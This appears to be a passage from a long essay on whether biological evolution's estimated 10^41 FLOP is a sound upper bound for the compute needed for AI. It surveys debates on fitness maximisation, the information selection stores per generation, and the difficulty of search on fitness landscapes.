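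Birch separates four claims that biologists make when they say that selection maximises fitness, and finds that theory alone supports none of them.

| Claim | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A population is stable only where its average fitness is at a maximum | Moran's two-gene model |
| Selection always pushes average fitness upwards | The wood that grows taller |
| A population is stable only when every organism has the best available form | Sickle-cell anaemia: one copy of the gene protects against malaria and two cause disease, so selection keeps producing both |
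| Selection always moves a population towards that best form | Types that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors |

Fisher's theorem holds in these cases only on a narrower reading, which George Price proposed in 1972. It then describes just the part of the change in fitness that would occur if the average effect of each gene stayed the same. In the wood, that part is positive in every generation, because tall trees always do better than their short neighbours. Birch objects that this part isn't the whole effect of selection, since selection also changes the average effects by making some genes more common. Grafen defends the theorem in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, arguing that Fisher's intuition is simple and robust but that he explained it badly.

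Alan Grafen has tried to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their own fitness. His proofs leave out mutation, and Birch replies that even without it, a population in which every organism maximises its fitness may not stay that way. Peter Hammerstein offers another defence, comparing evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before it reaches a terminus where organisms are doing as well as they can. His argument requires the environment to stay stable long enough for the right mutations to occur.

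None of this changes the 10^41 figure, because the anchor requires only that a process of that size produced intelligence, whatever the process was maximising. The debate weakens a looser idea, that evolution was an optimiser that would produce intelligence again if rerun. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* calls it misleading to treat natural selection as a kind of goal-directed choice, since populations climb towards higher fitness only under particular conditions and rarely by the steepest route.

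But intelligence can rise while fitness falls. Some theories of human evolution propose that cleverness helped our ancestors mainly to outwit one another. If so, it could have spread as height did in the wood, without making them better off on average.

### Traits that nobody was selected for

A trait can also exist without ever having been useful. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked their colleagues' habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces below the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which form whenever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists filled them with mosaics that suit the shape so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted triangles. Gould and Lewontin gave the human chin as one biological example, which they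 treated as a product of how two parts of the jaw grow.

The paper had many critics. Queller's (1995) *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* parodied its title and called it a "rhetorical programme". Biologists on both sides accept that by-products exist but disagree about how common they are.

Many of the abilities forecasters care about must be partly by-products. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so selection can't have built the brain for reading. The same goes for programming and proving theorems. Our ancestors' brains grew under selection for other things, perhaps finding food and managing rivals, and turned out to be capable of mathematics.

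Engineers who want an AI that can do mathematics could test candidates on mathematics from the start, which evolution never did. But if general intelligence arises as a by-product of meeting many different demands, a search that rewards only mathematics might produce a system with narrow mathematical skills. How much less compute engineers would need than the anchor assumes depends largely on how far general intelligence requires that variety of demands.

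### How much an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom treat evolution's lack of direction as a list of inefficiencies. Much of the power of natural selection goes to traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems in an arms race with parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and the effect of one mutation isn't used to predict the effect of a similar one. Populations also get stuck on local fitness peaks that an engineer might notice and avoid, for example by setting a series of gradually harder tests.

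Cotra suggests smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, which would address two more inefficiencies. Population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, and nobody tuned it to save computation, so populations were probably far larger than a search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of fitness, because a well-designed animal may die in a flood while a worse one lives.

Natural selection is a noisy process. A new mutation that gives its carrier a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, according to a result J. B. S. Haldane derived in 1927. If animals leave two surviving offspring on average, with the usual random variation, a breeder would need around 40,000 animals of each of two types to detect a 1% difference in their average number of surviving offspring with reasonable confidence. A direct test of problem-solving might reveal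 a difference in ability with far fewer animals.

These inefficiencies are not equally expensive in a sum that counts only the operations of neurons.

| Inefficiency | What an engineer could do | Likely saving in neural computation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on immunity, digestion and so on | Select only for intelligence | Fewer generations; a factor of ten if a tenth of selection was relevant |
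| Mutations that are always lethal | Stop trying them | Small, as many of the carriers die before their brains do much |
| Populations as large as the habitat can feed | Keep fewer animals | Possibly the largest, though fewer animals also means fewer mutations to choose from |
| Noisy survival | Test ability directly | Fewer animals for each comparison |
| Scoring over a whole life | Use shorter tests | About a factor of ten for a worm that lives for weeks; up to 10^4 for a one-day test of a creature that lives for decades |

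The last row follows from Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that a good test could take far fewer operations than running a brain for its natural lifespan. Such a test works less well for creatures that have to learn for years before they have abilities to test.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution also wastes computation by dividing it among a vast number of small learners, each of which dies soon after it starts to learn. AI developers instead put most of a compute budget into one large model, which Pope regards as the best way known to increase capability.

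Nobody has turned these considerations into a reliable total. Shulman and Bostrom mentioned savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 orders can't apply to Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP, since it would leave only 10^16, which at her rate a human brain performs in ten seconds. It is less absurd when applied to Shulman and Bostrom's own totals, which ran as high as 4 × 10^51. A saving of ten orders would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^31, the same as her short-horizon anchor. In the comments on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Kokotajlo said he wouldn't be surprised if optimising the simulation saved six orders, which would leave 10^35.

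Some forecasters respond by giving the evolution anchor less weight. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, would reduce its weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. That moves the forecast earlier, since this anchor has the highest compute estimate.

### Whether engineers can specify the target

Most of these savings require a test that rewards intelligence and nothing else. The psychologist Robert Tryon tried something similar with rats. From the 1920s he bred one line from the rats that made the fewest errors in a maze and another from those that made the most, and within several generations the two lines' error counts hardly overlapped. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave their descendants a wider set of tasks. The "bright" rats did better on some and the same or worse on others. They were also more motivated by food, while the "dull"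 rats were more afraid of the apparatus. Tryon had selected for performance in his maze, which depended only partly on intelligence.

Reproduction is a slow test, but an animal can't pass it through skill at test-taking alone. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that a slow, inefficient measure, such as death or reproductive success, corrects a fast, efficient one that may reward the wrong thing. An engineer who replaces survival with a faster test loses that correction.

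Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, and engineers don't need a perfect definition of intelligence to select for it more effectively than floods and famines did. They could use many different tests and replace any that the candidates learn to exploit. But each replacement takes human insight, which the anchor was supposed to make unnecessary.

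If engineers fail to find a good target, they lose the reduction in compute, but the requirement doesn't rise above the original figure. They could still select for survival in a simulated world, using whatever compute that world takes to run. A poor target is therefore a problem for anyone who has lowered the estimate to 10^31 or 10^35, but a much smaller one for Karnofsky, who needs only the upper bound.

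### Whether the rest was waste

The other assumption is that engineers can remove everything unrelated to intelligence without losing anything they need. The arms race with parasites may be a counterexample, even though it looks like pure waste. One leading explanation of sex is that parasites keep adapting to common combinations of genes, which gives an advantage to parents whose young have new ones. If that is right, parasites helped to maintain the shuffling of genes, which lets useful mutations from different ancestors come together in one animal.

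Computer scientists have seen a similar effect. In 1990 Danny Hillis used simulated evolution to search for short procedures that sort 16 numbers. On its own, the search found one that needed 65 comparisons. When Hillis added "parasites", sets of test numbers that evolved to make the sorting procedures fail, it found one that needed 61, one more than the human record.

Selecting directly for a goal can also make it harder to reach. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to cross a maze full of dead ends. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 succeeded. The maze was built to mislead a direct search, so the result shows only that such problems exist, and nobody knows whether evolving intelligence is one of them.

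Even the noise in natural selection may have been useful. *Fruit of Preterition* argues that when selection is noisy enough, a strategy that sacrifices quick gains for safety can survive until its greedy competitors die out. Without noise, those competitors would eliminate it at once. An engineer who removed all the noise might remove this protection too, although scoring candidates over longer periods could restore it.

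These examples weaken the case for the largest reductions in compute more than the case for reductions in general. Hillis replaced real parasites with a small program that made the tests harder, and Lehman and Stanley got variety by changing the scoring rule. Both projects kept the useful part of what looks like waste in evolution and ran it on the computers of the day. If general intelligence needs a wide range of demands, engineers will have to supply them, but they probably won't have to simulate 10^21 worms to do so.

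The upper bound is at risk only if selection favoured intelligence so weakly that a second run of evolution would usually end without it. An engineer could reduce that risk by rewarding intelligence directly, but this again requires a workable test for intelligence.

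## How much information does natural selection store per generation?

Population geneticists measure what selection has achieved by how much information it has added to the genome, not in FLOP. Their totals are tiny compared with 10^41. The best-known limit is about one bit per generation for a species, and the whole human genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. An engineer could still need a lot of compute to find the same result, because a short answer can take an enormous number of trials to find.

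### The one-bit limit

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each further bit halves the possibilities that remain, so choosing one of eight takes three bits.

Suppose that in an asexual species, every parent has two offspring and half of all offspring die before they can breed. The population starts with 1,024 equally common genotypes, one of which is the best. Even if every carrier of the best genotype survives, their share can only double each generation, starting from 1 in 1,024. After ten generations they make up the whole population. Choosing one genotype out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so the population has gained one bit per generation. Real populations gain less, because many deaths are accidents and most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

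Species that produce more young have a higher limit. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. Cutting 16 down to two means halving three times, so the limit is three bits. He applies the limit to the whole gene pool, not to each animal. On this reasoning, a species of 10^21 worms gains no more information per generation than a species of a thousand, and all the traits under selection share the same limit.

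### Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits

The idea of a speed limit goes back to J. B. S. Haldane, who asked in 1957 how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, retrace his reasoning. If animals without the new version are 1% more likely to die young, only those extra deaths help it spread, and Haldane called them selective deaths. In a species with one copy of each gene and a constant population of N, the total over the whole replacement is:

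selective deaths = N × ln(1/p)

Here p is the new version's starting frequency. If it starts in one animal in 10,000, the replacement takes 9.2 × N selective deaths. The strength of selection hardly changes this total, since weaker selection causes fewer selective deaths per generation but takes more generations. Animals usually carry two copies of each gene, which roughly doubles the total, and Haldane allowed for 20 to 30 × N. He assumed that selection could rarely account for more than about 10% of deaths. At a tenth of N selective deaths per generation, a species would need 300 generations to complete one replacement requiring 30 × N.

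Other geneticists later relaxed this limit. Warren Ewens objected that Haldane had compared the average animal with an ideal one carrying every improvement at once, which probably never exists. Comparing the average animal with the fittest one likely to be alive reduced the 300 generations to about 20. The 10% figure was also a guess. Matheson and colleagues analysed the survival of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight growing conditions. Selection accounted for far more than 10% of deaths in every condition, though the experiment did not represent natural conditions.

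Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) expressed the limit in bits. Kimura measured information by how improbable a result would be without selection. A gene version carried by one animal in 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over through luck alone, so if selection makes it take over, the gain is log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while replacements are under way. A theoretical value of 0.199 for that loss gives a rate of 0.199 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained around 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

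Kimura's total can exceed the information a genome stores. DNA has four possible bases at each site, so a site can hold at most two bits, even if the replacement that put the current base there counts as 13.3 bits by his measure.

### Whether sex raises the limit

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Robert Worden first published in 1995. He measures information in animals' bodies and behaviour instead of their DNA. By this measure, a species with only blue eyes has one more bit of information about eye colour than a species split evenly between blue and brown. For a species with N offspring per pair, his long-term limit is log2(N/2) bits per generation, which gives the same three bits for 16 offspring. He argued that the limit holds with or without sex, though he accepts that his proof was not rigorous.

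He expects actual rates to be much lower. In one of his examples, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages, each adding four bits and 2% in fitness. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one animal in 16 to half the population, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

Worden also estimated how much design information an animal brain could contain. He assumed 100 million generations since brains appeared and a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain, for a total of 10 million bits. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about two million years, so he concluded that it added at most a few percent to the design, and that a human brain is mainly a larger primate brain. This would support the expectation that engineers can get from ape-level to human-level AI by making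 the system bigger, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to reach ape level.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and only the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex and about √G bits with it, which is thousands of bits for a genome of 10^8 sites.

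The difference comes from the variation among offspring. If each site in a genome of G sites is good or bad at random, the number of good sites averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2, which is 5,000 when G is 10^8. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good sites. Sex mixes the parents' genes in new combinations, so the offspring vary almost as much as before and selection can repeat the gain. Without sex, the survivors' descendants are nearly identical to them, and selection soon uses up the variation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) also gives the square-root rate for sexual populations under this kind of selection.

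MacKay treats fitness as a sum of many terms, which Worden calls absurd. He argues that it is at least a product, because a protein doesn't work a little better with each correct DNA base, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. The difference matters less than he suggests, because when the fitter half survives, survival depends only on how the animals rank, and multiplying positive terms gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. His objection is stronger where a part is useless until several others are in place, because shuffling genes can then break up good combinations as well as create them.

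MacKay's rate can't last long in any case. A random genome of 10^8 sites has 5 × 10^7 bad ones, and at 4,000 per generation selection would correct most of them within tens of thousands of generations. There would be little left to gain over the next hundreds of millions of years.

### Protecting information from copying errors

New mutations keep damaging the information a species has gained, so the species also has to maintain it. Yudkowsky reasoned in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death. Mammals make about one copying error per 10^8 DNA bases per generation, so he concluded that one bit of selection could protect only about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes of information. But his simulation of a sexual population didn't match this result, and he withdrew the calculation. A second program, by Wei Dai, suggested that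 the amount of information a population can maintain rises with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

The computer scientist Chris Watkins derived the same inverse-square rule in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagines a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. Her friend Bob catches one of the flies she releases, sequences its genome and tries to decode what she selected for. The length of the longest message she can send reliably is the amount of information selection can maintain. With a mutation rate of u per site, this is about log N ÷ u bits without sex and up to about 1/u² bits with it. At one error per 10^8 bases, 1/u² is 10^16, over a million times what the human genome can hold. A population would need tens of millions of members to get near that maximum, but Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes is clearly not a general limit.

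### Weak selection on many genes

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They imagine the same population evolving many times with selection and many times without it, and measure in bits how far the two sets of outcomes differ. If selection always produces the same bases at n sites, it has stored 2n bits. If it makes some bases only slightly more likely, it has stored a fraction of a bit at each site. The limit is:

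information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures in bits how much fitness varies within the population. C is at most one bit if the fittest animals leave no more than twice the average number of offspring.

This limit is higher than Kimura's or Worden's by a factor of about N. Their models leave out chance, so selection alone has to take a gene version from rare to universal. In a real population, most of that rise can be luck, and selection only has to make it more likely. Selection can do this at thousands of sites at once, at a much lower cost per bit. For a sexual species with an effective size of 10,000 and a selection cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would fill a tenth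 of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, which stores fewer bits for the same cost, and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains.

Genetic drift limits weak selection. In a population with 10,000 copies of a gene, a new mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading to the whole population. An advantage of 0.001% raises that chance by only about a tenth, while an advantage of 0.1% makes it about 20 times higher. Drift largely outweighs an advantage when the advantage multiplied by the effective population size is well below one. For humans, whose effective population size is about 20,000, this applies to advantages well below 0.005%. A species with an effective size of ten million could respond to advantages 500 times smaller. Large-brained animals tend to have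 small populations, so selection was probably least sensitive to small advantages in the part of our ancestry where brains were growing.

Selection can have a large combined effect across many sites even when drift is stronger than selection at each one. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where the better version of each site raised fitness by 1%, little enough for drift to be stronger than selection at any one site. The better version ended up at about two-thirds of the sites, instead of the half expected by chance. The sites stored only 0.09 bits each but 88 bits in total, enough to make the population far fitter than expected by chance.

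### Bits compared with FLOP

As a rough example, if our ancestors gained a full bit in each of a billion one-year generations, they would have accumulated 10^9 bits. Dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by that figure gives 10^32 FLOP per bit. A human brain running at her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would take about three billion years to do that much computation.

The human genome provides a check on the 10^9 figure. It has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and much of it is probably random. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start by noting that the genome takes about 700 megabytes to write down and that small changes to at least 7% of it tend to lower fitness. Seven percent of the genome is 49 megabytes, or about 4 × 10^8 bits. Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%,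 which would be at most 9 × 10^8 bits.

| Estimate of the stored information | Bits | 10^41 FLOP divided by the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Design of an animal brain (Worden) | at most 10^7 | at least 10^34 |
| Gained since the start of the Cambrian (Kimura) | 10^8 | 10^33 |
| 7% of the human genome (Peck and Waxman) | 4 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^32 |
| 15% of the human genome | 9 × 10^8 | 10^32 |
| One bit a year for a billion years | 10^9 | 10^32 |
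| Every site in the human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^31 |

Peck and Waxman warn that counting sites under selection can badly overstate the information. They describe a model genome of 5 million sites in which the effect of changing any site depends on all the others. Evolution in this model stops after about 17 improvements, because any further single change would do harm. Every site then appears to be under selection, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though selection has changed only about 17 sites and the rest are still random. The count can also miss information, because drift can hide selection at sites that matter in combination, as in the simulation of 1,000 sites.

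The division in the table is also mismatched, because the 10^41 FLOP covers all the world's animals but the bits are those of a single lineage. Counting only that lineage's ancestors reduces the total to about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or 2 × 10^27 FLOP per bit. That is still huge, but it is an average over whatever animals happened to be alive, not the compute a search would need for each bit.

### Learning that dies with the animal

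Evolution takes so much computation per bit partly because selection records almost nothing of what a brain does. An animal may spend its life learning where food is and which neighbours are dangerous, but its offspring do not inherit those memories. Pope estimates that a human brain, at two learning updates per second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, the results of which are lost at death. By the simple limit, the entire gene pool gains about one bit over the same 20 years.

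Human culture is the exception, because people teach one another. Pope calculates that even if teaching preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This assumes that one brain update adds at least as much as a generation of selection, which is a guess. But even a much smaller advantage would fit how fast technology has changed while our genes have changed little.

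So the genome alone doesn't specify everything a modern adult can do. Rerunning evolution until it produced a human genome would yield a newborn, who would still have to learn. Simulating that learning adds little compute to the anchor. A 32-year lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 10^24 FLOP, and even 10^11 such lifetimes, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, would take 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

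The lost learning doesn't reduce the upper bound. A faithful rerun would still have to compute a worm's neural activity, because that activity helped determine whether the worm had descendants. An engineer could do better by copying what one candidate has learned into the next, but that would no longer be a rerun of natural selection.

### Why a small result can need a large search

The number of bits stored is a poor guide to how many steps it takes to find them. For example, a lock with 30 on-off switches has a 30-bit combination. If the lock opens only when every switch is right and gives no other clue, finding the combination takes about 500 million tries on average. If it clicks each time a switch moves to the right position, finding the combination takes at most 30 flips. The first search takes over ten million times as many steps to find the same amount of information.

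The information limits set a minimum number of fitness tests for a search that works purely by selection. Hledík and colleagues note that in a genetic algorithm, population size counts the number of fitness tests. If half the candidates breed, their limit is about one bit per candidate tested, so storing 10^9 bits would take at least about a billion tests. If each test ran a human-sized brain for 25 years at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be 8 × 10^32 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. Shorter tests would reduce it further. The limits therefore allow for a search that uses far less compute, but they don't show that one exists. Reaching the minimum would require many small, nearly independent effects, and nobody knows whether the genes that build brains behave that way.

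*Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) illustrates how much testing an evolutionary search can require when changes depend on one another. Alok Raj, an engineer at Cisco, imagines evolving an agent that can learn in 25 years what an average person can. He assumes that it needs 400 million bits of built-in structure, which is within the range of estimates for useful information in the human genome. His agents reproduce asexually and improve in steps of 30 bits, and no step helps until all 30 bits are right. Finding each step therefore requires testing 2^30 (about a billion) agents. Larger agents take longer to test, up to 25 years each, and the whole search takes 1.7 × 10^17 agent-years.

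At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about 5 × 10^39 FLOP, within a factor of 20 of Cotra's total. The closeness means little, because Raj chose 30 bits to match an assumed population of a billion agents. If each step needed 20 bits instead, the same formula would require nearly 700 times less compute for an agent with the same 400 million bits. In his model, halving the stored information cuts the compute by a factor of four, while adding one bit to each step nearly doubles it. The compute required therefore depends much more on how many changes must be present together before any of them helps than on how much information the genome ends up holding.

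## What do fitness landscapes say about the difficulty of the search?

Biologists use fitness landscapes, which map every possible genotype to its fitness, to study how the effects of mutations depend on one another. A population can reach high fitness in a few steps on some landscapes, while on others with just as many genes, no feasible amount of computation would get it there. Nobody has measured the landscape on which brains evolved, so biologists can't confirm that a search with 10^41 FLOP would usually succeed. The best evidence that such a search could succeed is that evolution did on Earth.

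### Wright's picture

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in 1932. Each possible genotype is a point on a terrain, its height is its fitness, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. If harmful mutations never spread, and each helpful one spreads through the whole population before the next arrives, the population behaves like a single walker who only steps uphill. Biologists call this an adaptive walk. It stops at a local peak, where every neighbouring genotype is less fit. Wright worried that a species could end up on a low peak, with valleys between it and many higher ones.

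Valleys come from epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. The table gives invented fitness values for two cases, using one gene with versions a and A and another with versions b and B.

| Genotype | Fitness in case 1 | Fitness in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ab | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| aB | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In case 1, A lowers fitness alongside b but raises it alongside B, which is called sign epistasis. A population at ab can still reach AB, but only by acquiring B first. In case 2, each mutation is harmful unless the other is already present, so an adaptive walk that starts at ab never leaves. This is called reciprocal sign epistasis. If every mutation affects fitness, a landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis.

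A third gene can let a population acquire two changes that otherwise wouldn't help it. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives an example in which the population first acquires version C of this gene, which makes the other two changes helpful, and then loses C once it has both.

Sign epistasis is common in real genes. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), describes a well-known 2006 experiment on a bacterial enzyme that gives resistance to an antibiotic. Five mutations together greatly increase that resistance. Bacteria could acquire them in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18.

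### Peaks in the NK model

Much of the theory uses the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman helped to devise in the 1980s, long before he argued that evolution is not an algorithm. In the model, a genotype has N genes, usually with two versions each. Each gene adds a number to total fitness that depends on its own version and the versions of K other genes. If K is 2, three genes determine each number, so the modeller fills in a table of eight possible values for every gene, normally at random.

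When K is 0, the genes act independently, so there is one peak, and a population reaches it in at most N steps. When K is N − 1, changing any gene randomly redraws every gene's contribution to fitness, so a genotype's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours' fitness, and peaks are common. A genotype with n neighbours is a peak if its fitness is the highest of n + 1 random draws, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). A stretch of nine DNA bases has 27 neighbours, because each base can change to three others, so about one sequence in 28 would be a peak.

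Srivastava and colleagues report that the number of peaks is a poor guide to how hard a landscape is to climb, although Wright feared that more peaks would make it harder. On a completely random landscape of long DNA sequences, uphill paths lead to an average peak from about 53% of all genotypes. NK landscapes in which each gene interacts with only a few others have fewer peaks, but the chance that any uphill path connects two distant genotypes falls towards zero as the number of genes grows. Small groups of genes with the pattern of case 2 block these paths, whatever the rest of the genome contains.

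### Climbs that take too long

Wright assumed that selection would "easily carry the species to the nearest peak". Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, showed that this can be false by proving that some NK landscapes with K equal to 2 have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. His proof, which needs no unproved assumption, translates a logic problem already known to have this property into a landscape, so that each improvement in the logic problem corresponds to exactly one uphill step.

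A more general result depends on an assumption from complexity theory. Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local peak on NK landscapes with K of 2 or more is as hard as any problem in PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems where the aim is to find a solution that no small change improves. Complexity theorists normally assume that some PLS problems can't be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on all such landscapes, even with sex, drift and many mutations at once.

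This assumption is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. But nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, and the assumption about PLS still stands.

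Even a landscape with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis can take too long to climb. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about another kind of search to show that, on some of these landscapes, a population taking random uphill steps needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of the number of genes. Leaving out constants, a million genes would take e^100 steps, or about 3 × 10^43, although every starting point has a path to the peak of under a million steps. Srivastava and colleagues quote an example from his 2019 paper, in which a population on a landscape with 120 genes would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak, even if it completed a step every second.

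In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints to Understand the Complexity of Local Search*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) looked for landscapes where the climb to a fitness peak is certain to be quick. If each gene has two versions, genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions contains no loops, the longest possible climb grows only with the square of the number of genes. But if genes can have three versions, even a simple chain of interactions allows an exponentially long climb.

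These landscapes are worst cases that mathematicians built to be difficult. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from them, because nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature and the models leave out most of biology. The theorems also concern the time to reach a peak, and our ancestors didn't need to be at one to become intelligent. A population on a very long climb always has another improvement available, so its fitness keeps rising. For the anchor, the theorems mean we can't assume that a process which always moves uphill must arrive somewhere good within a reasonable time.

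### Discovering a new function

A flat landscape is difficult for another reason. Selection can't guide a population where mutations don't affect fitness. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) estimates how long an asexual population takes to discover a gene with a new function. In the paper's basic model, a sequence performs the function if it is similar enough to an ideal sequence, and all other sequences are equally fit. The population wanders at random until it finds a sequence that works.

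The time evolution takes to discover a working gene depends on how closely a sequence must match the ideal one to function. DNA has four bases, so a random sequence differs from the ideal at about three-quarters of its positions. If sequences that different work, the discovery time grows polynomially with the length of the gene, but if the function requires a closer match, it grows exponentially.

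Random mutations tend to undo a sequence's match to the ideal. If a sequence matches the ideal at half its positions, half of all mutations hit a matching position and spoil it. The other half hit a mismatched position, but only a third of those put in the right base. A mutation is therefore three times as likely to move the sequence away from the ideal as towards it.

A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 bases long. If its function requires a match at half of them, only about one random sequence in 10^64 will work. Crockford and colleagues estimate that no more than 10^40 cells have ever lived. If each had tried a new random sequence, the chance of finding the function would have been about one in 10^24.

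Searching in parallel doesn't solve the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if one search takes exponential time, a polynomial number of independent searches starting far from the target will almost certainly fail within polynomial time. Sexual reproduction speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length. The anchor's estimate includes 10^21 worms at a time, which would hardly improve the odds on such a landscape.

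Chatterjee and colleagues describe one way the search can become easier, which they call a regeneration process. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the copy may be only a few mutations away from a useful new gene. Most copies never become useful, but duplication keeps supplying more. If a 1,000-base copy needs two particular changes, the chance that its next two random mutations are the right ones is about one in 4.5 million. Doubling the length makes this four times less likely, so the expected number of attempts grows polynomially with length. Evolution can therefore solve a new problem quickly if it has already solved a similar one and keeps returning to that starting point.

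The biologist Claus Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, thought this added nothing. He compared the exponential result to an argument popular with creationists, who use theorems about search to claim that evolution can do no better than chance. Those theorems average over every possible landscape, most of which are completely disordered, while evolution only has to work on biological ones. On a perfectly smooth landscape, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Wilke argued that theorists can build models with almost any search time, so only evidence can show which models resemble nature. He called the regeneration process a tautology because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed.

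Wilke also cited evidence that new functions appear quickly. Laboratory bacteria and simulated organisms have evolved complicated functions within a few thousand generations, and by one study's estimate, 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is good evidence against exponential search times for single genes, but much weaker evidence about brains, which depend on many genes working together. According to Wilke, the main open problem is how close different fit organisms are to each other genetically.

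### Neutral networks

Flat regions of a fitness landscape can also help a population. Many mutations leave an organism's observable traits (its phenotype) unchanged. Genotypes with the same phenotype often form a neutral network, linked by single mutations. A population can drift across this network without losing fitness and reach genotypes very different from the original. Phenotypes that were many mutations away may then be only one away.

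If fitness is random, a connected neutral network that borders n other phenotypes has a 1/(n + 1) probability of being a peak, just as a single genotype with n neighbours does. A network that borders 999 phenotypes therefore has only a one in 1,000 chance of being a dead end. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which researchers assigned fitness at random in three biologically realistic maps from genotype to phenotype. The structure of the maps still made the fittest phenotype easier to reach.

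But a population may not take an uphill or level path even when one exists. Some phenotypes have vastly more genotypes than others, and populations find these common phenotypes orders of magnitude sooner. A common phenotype can spread through the whole population even when a rarer, fitter one was reachable. A population can also get trapped in a large network, wandering without finding an exit. In simulations with biomorphs, computer-drawn shapes that grow from a few genes, 32% of the walks were still going after a million steps. The rest stopped on local peaks, and very few reached the target shape.

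### Landscapes that biologists have measured

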